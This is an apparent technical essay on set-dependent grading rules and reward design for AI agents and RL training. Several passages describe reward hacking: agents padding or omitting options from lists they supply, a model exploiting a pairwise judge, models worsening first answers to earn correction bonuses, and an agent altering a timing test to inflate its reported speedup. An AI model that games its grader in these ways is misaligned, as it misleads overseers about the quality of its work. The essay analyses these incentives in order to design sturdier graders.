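Team-GRPO corrects for set-dependent rewards by crediting each response with the difference between the group's average reward with and without it. Groups of two need a separate baseline, because removing one response leaves the other with nothing to be compared with. The correction takes little extra compute when the reward compares responses in pairs, but it requires an extra evaluation for each response if a judge model has to grade the whole group together.

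Training with Team-GRPO can also lower the quality of individual answers compared with GRPO. On a test of open-ended requests, with groups of two, the first answer scored 8.51 after Team-GRPO and 9.04 after GRPO. Team-GRPO raised the average number of distinct answers in ten attempts from 4.33 to 4.56, while GRPO reduced it to 2.65. A developer whose users see only one answer might reasonably prefer GRPO.

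When responses are graded by their percentile within the group, the average grade is always 0.5 if there are no ties, so no change to the model can raise it. Training on these grades can still improve the responses. If each response has a fixed value, a response can lower the others' percentiles only by being better than them, so competition between responses does no harm.

When a judge reads several responses together, the grade it gives one may depend on the others. A response could then raise its grade by making the others look worse, without being any better itself. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports a related failure with a judge model that compared two solutions and gave 1 to the one it preferred and 0 to the other. The model being trained learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge evaluated each solution alone. The paper attributes this to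 the judge preferring solutions for reasons other than correctness, so the experiment doesn't show that responses were undermining each other.

### Agents that list their own alternatives

An agent can affect its reward even more directly if it supplies the alternatives in the reference set. Suppose it chooses supplier B and then has to list the suppliers it considered:

| List the agent submits | B's percentile grade | B's regret |
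|---|---|---|
| All five suppliers | 0.75 | 2 |
| All five, plus one worth 0 | 0.80 | 2 |
| All except A | 1.00 | 0 |

Listing weak suppliers raises the reward under the percentile grade but not under regret, while leaving out A raises it under both. If the list has n options and the chosen one has a percentile grade of g, adding a worthless option raises the grade by (1 − g)/n, and omitting a better one raises it by g/(n − 2). For B, adding a worthless supplier raises the grade by 0.05, and omitting A raises it by 0.25, five times as much.

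GRPO would magnify even the smaller gain. Suppose the agent makes eight attempts and chooses B each time, but adds one worthless supplier to the list in four of them. The unpadded attempts get a grade of 0.75 and the padded ones get 0.80. Dividing by the standard deviation turns these into advantages of −1 and +1, so training would strongly encourage padding even though the choice never changed. With regret as the grade, all eight attempts would score the same and the model would learn nothing from them. But if four attempts left out A instead of adding a worthless supplier, regret would also give those four an advantage of +1.

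Training can produce this behavior without the agent intending it, because training reinforces whatever happened to earn a higher reward. An agent that always picks the best supplier gains nothing by changing the list. The incentive arises when the agent can't tell which supplier is best or when finding out takes effort. An agent that discovers A after signing with B would also get a worse grade for reporting A than for leaving it out, whichever of the two grades the developer uses.

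The formulas suggest that training on set-dependent grades could make agents pad their lists or omit better options, but no published experiment appears to have measured whether it does. The closest evidence comes from methods that reward a model for improving on its own first answer, where a bad first answer leaves more room for improvement.

Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, trained models to answer a question, argue against their answer and then give a final one. They say they had seen models make their first answer worse so they could correct it later, but they don't say how often. This didn't happen in their final experiments, where first answers became more accurate.

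The same study also tested SCoRe, an earlier method that gives a ten-point bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one. If each correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 11 points, while two right answers earn two. The accuracy of first answers still rose, from 53.3% to 55.3% with one model and from 27.0% to 32.9% with another. SCoRe first trains only the second answer while keeping the first close to the original model's, which may have prevented the models from learning to give wrong first answers. An incentive to worsen the answer used for comparison therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to do so.

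Agents have tampered with comparisons in other tasks. In an example from *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), an agent that had to speed up a program changed the test, including by making the original version look slower, and most of the reported improvement came from those changes. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes a safeguard for similar tasks, which restores the correct settings before timing the original program. As a comparable safeguard for the supplier decision, someone other than the agent could draw up the list.

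## Which grading rules stay stable, and how to test one

Even if someone trustworthy draws up the list of options, the grader still has to choose a formula. Two short proofs show that few formulas keep grades the same whenever the list changes, though such a formula might seem the safest choice.

### What a stable grade can depend on

Write g(x, S) for the grade of option x when the reference set is S, which always includes x. Suppose this grade stays the same whenever the grader adds or removes another option. Start from any S and remove the other options one at a time. None of these steps changes the grade, so

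g(x, S) = g(x, {x})

The right-hand side is the option's grade on its own, which doesn't depend on S. A grade that stays the same under every change to the list is therefore absolute. Some formulas can't grade an option on its own. The percentile formula, for example, divides zero by zero. The conclusion still holds, because the grader can turn S into any other reference set by adding the missing options and then removing the surplus ones.

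Now suppose the grade may change when the best option changes, but not otherwise. Let b be the best option in S, and remove everything except x and b. The best option is the same after every step, so

g(x, S) = g(x, {x, b})

A stable grade can depend only on the chosen option and the best one. Regret meets this condition, as do the ratio of the two values (63/65, or 0.97, for supplier B) and a yes-or-no grade for whether the agent picked the best option. The percentile grade, min-max grade, standard score and dominance share don't meet it, because adding or removing a worse option can change them.

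The choice between regret and the ratio depends on what the values mean. If adding ten points to every value shouldn't matter, the grade has to depend on the difference between the two values, as regret does. If doubling every value shouldn't matter, it has to depend on their ratio. If neither change should matter, only the yes-or-no grade is left, because shifting and rescaling can turn any mistake into a choice of 0 when 1 was available. A grade unaffected by both changes can therefore measure the size of a mistake only if it uses a further reference point, such as the worst option or a random pick.

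### When the best option depends on events

The second proof assumes that one option is best. Suppose instead that the best supplier depends on whether a port stays open, and that a sixth supplier, F, is useful only if the port closes.

| Supplier | Value if the port is open | Value if the port is closed | Largest regret without F | Largest regret with F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 50 | 6 | 25 |
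| B | 70 | 56 | 10 | 19 |
| F | 0 | 75 | not on the list | 80 |

A cautious company might use the minimax regret rule, which means picking the supplier whose largest regret is smallest. It would then pick A if F is not an option and B if F is, even though F has by far the largest regret. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that any option with the lowest cost in at least one scenario can become the minimax regret choice if someone adds a suitable new option. Someone who wants the company to choose B could therefore invent F.

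Weak options and decoys cannot cause this reversal. Under minimax regret, adding an option does not change the existing options' grades if, in every scenario, some existing option is at least as good. *Maximin Safety* (2015) uses this property to show that minimax regret cannot produce the decoy effect. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) adopts a version of it as an axiom, but notes that minimax regret still violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). F can change the result because no other option is as good when the port is closed.

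*Maximin Safety* also proposes a mirror-image rule, which measures how far an option stays above the worst outcome instead of how far it falls below the best. Under this rule, adding options that are never strictly worst doesn't change the grades. This is poor protection for a grader, because very bad options are the easiest to invent.

Averaging regret over the scenarios avoids the reversal. If the port is equally likely to be open or closed, adding F raises A's average regret from 3 to 12.5 and B's from 5 to 14.5, so A stays two points ahead. But the grader needs to know how likely each scenario is.

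### The same choice on six lists

The agent picks supplier B in every row of this table, and only the list of options changes. Each copy counts as half a win in the percentile grade.

| Reference set | Percentile grade | Regret | Min-max grade | Dominance share | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five original suppliers | 0.75 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 63 |
| Weak option at (0, 0) added | 0.80 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 63 |
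| Decoy at (75, 45) added | 0.80 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 63 |
| Copy of B added | 0.70 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 63 |
| Better option at (90, 60) added | 0.60 | 12 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 63 |
| Only A and B kept | 0.00 | 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 63 |

The value stays at 63 even when the agent passes up a supplier worth 75, so complete stability isn't always desirable. Regret rises from 2 to 12 when that supplier is added and stays at 2 in every other row. The dominance share falls to 0.40 whether the added option is the better supplier, the decoy or the copy, so a reader can't tell from the fall whether the agent missed anything.

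A better option should lower the grade only if the agent could have chosen it. If the supplier at (90, 60) had no spare capacity, or first made an offer a week after the deadline, it wasn't in the option set and doesn't belong in the reference set. The case is harder if the agent would have had to search for the supplier. If the grader wants to evaluate the search as well as the choice, the reference set should include suppliers that a reasonable search would have found; otherwise, it should leave them out.

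### Frozen reference sets

A grader who prefers percentiles can fix the reference set in advance and reuse it for every agent. The percentile is then an absolute grade by the first proof, because the current list no longer affects it.

Suppose the frozen set contains ten past offers worth 10, 20, 30, up to 100. B is worth 63, so it beats six of them and gets 0.60, however many weak suppliers, copies or decoys join the current list. But A, worth 65, also gets 0.60, because no past offer lies between 63 and 65. A larger frozen set would probably separate them. The grade still wouldn't show whether the agent passed up a better offer, because B would get the same grade whether or not the supplier worth 75 was available.

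One remedy is to grade the best current option against the same frozen set and report the difference between its grade and the chosen option's. The supplier worth 75 beats seven past offers and gets 0.70, which is 0.10 more than B. This difference depends only on the chosen option, the best one and the frozen set, so adding a better option can change it but adding a weak one can't. The difference has no units.

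Frozen sets also become outdated. If every supplier improves its cost saving by 20 points, B's value rises to 73 and its percentile to 0.70, even though the company could get similar improvements from other suppliers. Replacing the past offers with recent ones would correct this, but the new grades would not be comparable with the old ones.

The choice of opponent is especially important when there is a single frozen opponent, as in some rankings of language models. If a share p of the models beats it and the rest lose to it, the results distinguish two models only when one won and the other lost. That is about 2p(1 − p) of all pairs, which is half when p is 0.5 but only 18% when p is 0.1. Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured how often two models got different verdicts on the same request. The rate was 45% with o3 as the opponent and 61% with o3 Mini, the most informative of the 22 opponents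 they tried. The 61% is above half because their judge could also distinguish clear wins from slight ones.

They calculate that detecting a model that wins 55% of the requests on which verdicts differ takes 617 such requests. With o3 as the opponent, that requires 1,372 requests in total, but the benchmark has only 750. They suggest publishing how often the opponent's verdicts separate models. That figure needs rechecking from time to time, because an opponent of middling strength today will be weak once newer models arrive.

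Freezing also helps in training, because a response keeps the same grade whenever it is used. In *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) have the original model write 24 responses per prompt before training. They use these responses to estimate the constant Z, which also appears in QRPO's mathematics, and never update the estimate. The trainer can therefore mix demonstrations, old responses and new ones without regrading any of them. Keeping the old responses raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks by 1.87 percentage points.

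However, an error in the frozen estimate lasts throughout training. The logarithm of the estimate is too low on average, which makes the training targets too high. Cheng and colleagues show that doubling the number of reference responses roughly halves this bias.

### Random, human and optimal anchors

Fixed anchors, such as the scores of a random player and a skilled human, work like a frozen set with two members. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced a widely used collection of Atari games for testing agents, also considered a min-max scale running from the worst agent in the comparison to the best. On that scale, one agent got a perfect 1.0 on Venture, although no agent came close to a human's score.

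Human anchors solve this problem and have lasted a long time. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still uses scores for random play and a professional player that Mnih and colleagues published more than a decade earlier. The usual formula is

normalized score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

The distance between the anchors determines how much each point counts. In Breakout, random play scores 1.7 and the human scores 30.5, so 28.8 extra points raise the normalized score by 1. In Private Eye, the same rise takes about 69,500 points. An agent that scores 300 in Breakout gets a normalized score of 10.4, which raises an average over 26 games about as much as going from random play to human level in ten of them.

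The choice of anchor can also change which agent ranks first. In *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020) warn about dividing each agent's scores by those of a reference agent and then averaging. Suppose agent A scores 20 and 10 on two tasks, and agent B scores 10 and 20. With B as the reference, A averages (2 + 0.5)/2 = 1.25 and B averages 1. With A as the reference, B averages 1.25 and A averages 1. With the geometric mean, the square root of the product of the two ratios, the agents tie whichever one is the reference.

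Jordan and colleagues also reject comparisons with randomly generated players, since most play so badly that every trained agent gets close to 1. They instead compare each result with a weighted mixture of results from all the algorithms under evaluation. This spreads the scores out, but adding an algorithm can then change every algorithm's grade.

If the best possible result is known, it can replace the human anchor. Luo (2026), in *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, grades learning agents this way on small artificial tasks, with random play at 0 and an optimal player at 1. The grade then equals

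1 − regret / (optimal − random)

so it is regret on a fixed scale. Agents cannot outgrow the upper anchor, but they can crowd up against it. In one of Luo's tests, three versions of an agent scored 0.997, 0.999 and 1.000, which says little about which is better.

Outside games, the lower anchor, which is the value of a random pick, can change with the list of options. For the five suppliers, a random pick is worth 49.6 on average, which puts B at 0.87 on the scale from random to best. Adding five worthless suppliers to the list lowers that average to 24.8 and raises B to 0.95. To prevent this, the grader would have to fix the value of a random pick in advance, perhaps from a sample of the market.

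### How a human baseline wore out

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of unfamiliar puzzle games that tests how well AI agents explore and learn. ARC Prize, the organization that runs it, had people play each game for the first time and counted their actions. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent takes a, the agent's score for that level is

(h/a)²

up to a limit of 1.15. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 0.25.

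The baseline was originally the second-best human on each level. In *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize explains that this standard was so strict that one unlucky early choice could largely determine a player's score. ARC Prize switched to the median human and raised the limit from 1.00 to 1.15. Suppose five people finish a level in 8, 10, 14, 16 and 25 actions. An agent that takes 14 would have scored (10/14)² = 0.51 under the old baseline and scores 1.00 under the new one. The change was reasonable, but scores from before and after it are not comparable.

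The new baseline is already much less useful for comparing the strongest agents. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 99.9% in a set-up that preserved its reasoning between requests. In the same set-up, at a different effort setting, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and took 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. An agent reaches the limit of 1.15 once it takes about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, so a later model could take half as many actions as Astra and get almost the same score.

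Raising the limit would reveal such differences, but it would also let a few levels with very high scores dominate the total, which the limit is meant to prevent. Harder games would probably help more, though they would need new human baselines.

### Fixed scales for each criterion

When grading on several criteria, a grader can either fix each criterion's scale or set it from the options on the list. According to *Multi-criteria analysis*, a British government manual, this choice should not affect the ranking. That is true only if the grader adjusts the weights whenever the range of scores changes.

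*The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) gives an example in which the choice of scale changes the winner. A buyer gives price 70% of the weight and compares three cars that cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The most expensive one is the best on fuel economy, performance and style. If each scale runs from the worst of the three cars to the best, the cheapest car wins with 7.0 points and the most expensive gets 3.0, because a $200 difference counts as the largest possible difference in price. On fixed scales of $10,000 to $20,000 for price, 10 to 40 miles per gallon for fuel economy and 0 to 10 for the rest, the most expensive car wins by 4.8 to 4.2.

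Reducing the weight of price to match its narrow range would also correct the result, but people rarely reduce it enough. Monat cites an index that is 0 when people ignore the range and 1 when they adjust fully for it. It averaged 0.34 in two of the studies that measured it.

The manual notes that fixed scales require extra judgments about the extremes and make weights harder to set. Monat would let decision makers choose the extremes from their own experience and aspirations, while other researchers have used legal limits, customers' constraints or the highest and lowest values anyone expects. Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) warns against making the range too narrow, especially if the analyst uses it to screen out options.

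SPOTIS is a method built on fixed scales. Dezert, Tchamova and colleagues, in *The SPOTIS Rank Reversal Free Method for Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Support*, start by setting a lowest and highest score for each criterion. An option's distance from the ideal on that criterion is

|score − ideal score| / (highest − lowest)

and its grade is the weighted average of these distances, so lower is better. With equal weights and bounds of 0 and 100, the suppliers get

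A: (0.20 + 0.50)/2 = 0.35

B: (0.50 + 0.24)/2 = 0.37

A wins, and no supplier that joins or leaves the list can change either number. This prevents the reversals that affect TOPSIS. The winner can still depend on the bounds. If the grader decides that no serious supplier scores below 14 on reliability and raises the lower bound to match, A gets 0.391 and B gets 0.390, so B wins.

Dezert and colleagues regard the choice of bounds as an open question. They suggest asking experts and then varying the bounds to see whether the ranking holds. In their main example, a choice among four cars, changing the price bounds swaps the bottom two. With bounds of €14,000 and €16,000, a Suzuki scores 0.578 and an Opel 0.580, which puts the Suzuki ahead because lower scores are better. With bounds of €10,000 and €20,000, the Opel leads with 0.522 to the Suzuki's 0.544. A Toyota comes first and a Volkswagen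 second in both cases.

Options outside the bounds are also a problem. A €13,000 car would be cheaper than the €14,000 ideal. The grader could treat its price as €14,000, which hides part of its advantage, or change the bounds and regrade every car.

### Reference options that mark levels

ELECTRE-Score, a method by Figueira and colleagues, gives each option a range of scores by comparing it with reference options chosen in advance. The bottom of the range is the score of the highest level whose reference options the option beats, and the top is the score of the lowest level whose reference options beat it. The analyst sets the levels' scores by laying out cards for the levels, with more blank cards between two levels to show a larger gap.

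In a simplified version, one option beats another only if it dominates it. Suppose the grader uses these four reference options:

| Level | Cost saving | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 30 | 30 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 75 | 75 | 75 |
| 100 | 90 | 90 |

A and B both dominate the option at level 50, and only the option at level 100 dominates them, so both get a range of 50 to 100. C gets 25 to 75. The method leaves open whether A or B is better, which is sensible if nobody can justify a set of weights, but such wide ranges are of little use for measuring small mistakes. The full method weighs the criteria for and against each option, so it can rank some pairs that dominance leaves undecided.

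Figueira and colleagues require the levels to be clearly separate, which makes it harder to favor one supplier but doesn't prevent it. In one version of this condition, every reference option must dominate at least one option on each lower level, and at least one option on each higher level must dominate it. This rules out placing an option at (75, 45) on level 75, because it doesn't dominate the one at (50, 50). But it allows one at (78, 50), which A dominates and B does not. With that option on level 75, A's range becomes 75 to 100 and B's stays at 50 to 100.

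COMET, another method whose rankings don't depend on the list, asks experts to judge artificial options that cover combinations of scores. Shih and colleagues warn that the number of these options can grow rapidly. Five criteria with three levels each produce 243 combinations.

### A stress test for grading rules

A grader can measure how much these problems matter by changing the lists. This test requires recorded decisions by at least two agents and a value or set of scores for every option.

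1. Grade every decision twice without changing anything. If a judge model supplies the values, this shows how much the grades vary by chance.
2. Add one weak option to each list, then five.
3. Add an exact copy of the chosen option, then copies of the best and worst options. Repeat this with near-duplicates that differ by a point or a few words.
4. Add a decoy that the chosen option dominates but its closest rival does not, then one that favors the rival.
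5. Remove a random fifth of the options, but keep every option that an agent chose. Repeat this 400 times, which is enough to estimate how often agents swap places with a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points.
6. Add a better option that the agents could have chosen. If the grade is meant to show missed opportunities, it should get worse.
7. For each kind of change, report the lowest and highest grade of each decision and the share of agent pairs that swap places.

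The grader should run the test with the original values and, if a judge model supplied those values, run it again with fresh ones. Changes that appear only in the second run come from the judge, and scoring each option in a separate prompt may remove them. If near-duplicate options cause most of the changes, grouping those options may help.

Removing one of the four other suppliers gives supplier B a percentile grade between 0.67 and 1.00, a min-max grade between 0.90 and 1.00 and a dominance share between 0.33 and 0.67, depending on which one is removed. Its regret falls to 0 if A is removed and otherwise stays at 2.

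Agents P and Q show why the test should also cover swaps. P picks supplier B and the best freight carrier, while Q picks supplier A and a carrier two points below the best. Each agent loses two points in total. The table gives P's average grade minus Q's.

| Change to the supplier list | Percentile grade | Min-max grade | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.025 | −0.008 | 0 |
| One worthless supplier added | 0.000 | +0.001 | 0 |
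| Five worthless suppliers added | +0.044 | +0.001 | 0 |
| Copy of B added | −0.050 | −0.008 | 0 |
| Better supplier at (90, 60) added | 0.000 | −0.003 | 0 |

Q leads, ties or trails on percentile grades, depending on the list. The min-max gaps are so small that a grader should probably call them ties, and the regret grades are tied in every row.

On a long list, passing the random-removal step is weak evidence that a grading rule is stable. If an option beats 75 of 100 others, removing 20 of them at random typically changes its percentile grade by only 0.02. If half the list were worthless shell companies, about half would still be shell companies after random removal, so the test would miss their effect on the grade. Removing all the options from one source at a time is a better test. In the earlier example of a directory half full of shell companies, it would cut B's grade from 0.875 to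 0.75.

If the agents write their own lists of options, the grader should also search for the change to the list that raises each agent's grade most. For regret, that change is leaving out the best option, so the list needs an independent check whichever formula is used.

### Choosing a rule

Regret is the best default for judging a single choice when each option has a credible value and someone other than the agent has looked for better options. Reporting the chosen option's value as well helps, because an agent with only bad options can have a regret of 0. If the company only needs to know whether a supplier is good enough, the value and a pass mark are sufficient.

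When several agents face the same decisions, the grader can rank them by average value without finding the best option. When they face different decisions, the grader needs to measure regret in a common unit, or on a scale fixed in advance for each type of decision, with explicit weights for importance. Even then, an agent with easier decisions will tend to score better.

A percentile describes a supplier's place in a market well, as long as the reference set is a random sample and the grade is reported with its date and source. Percentiles work poorly for averaging an agent's mistakes.

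If people can't agree on weights, the grader can still flag every choice that another available option dominates. This catches clear mistakes without ranking the remaining choices. The dominance share ranks them, but adding a single decoy can change the order.

Tracking agents over several years requires a frozen reference set or fixed anchors, which will eventually become too easy. The grader should keep every agent's original choices and the options it had, so that when a new set replaces the old one, the grader can regrade earlier agents against it instead of comparing grades from two different scales.
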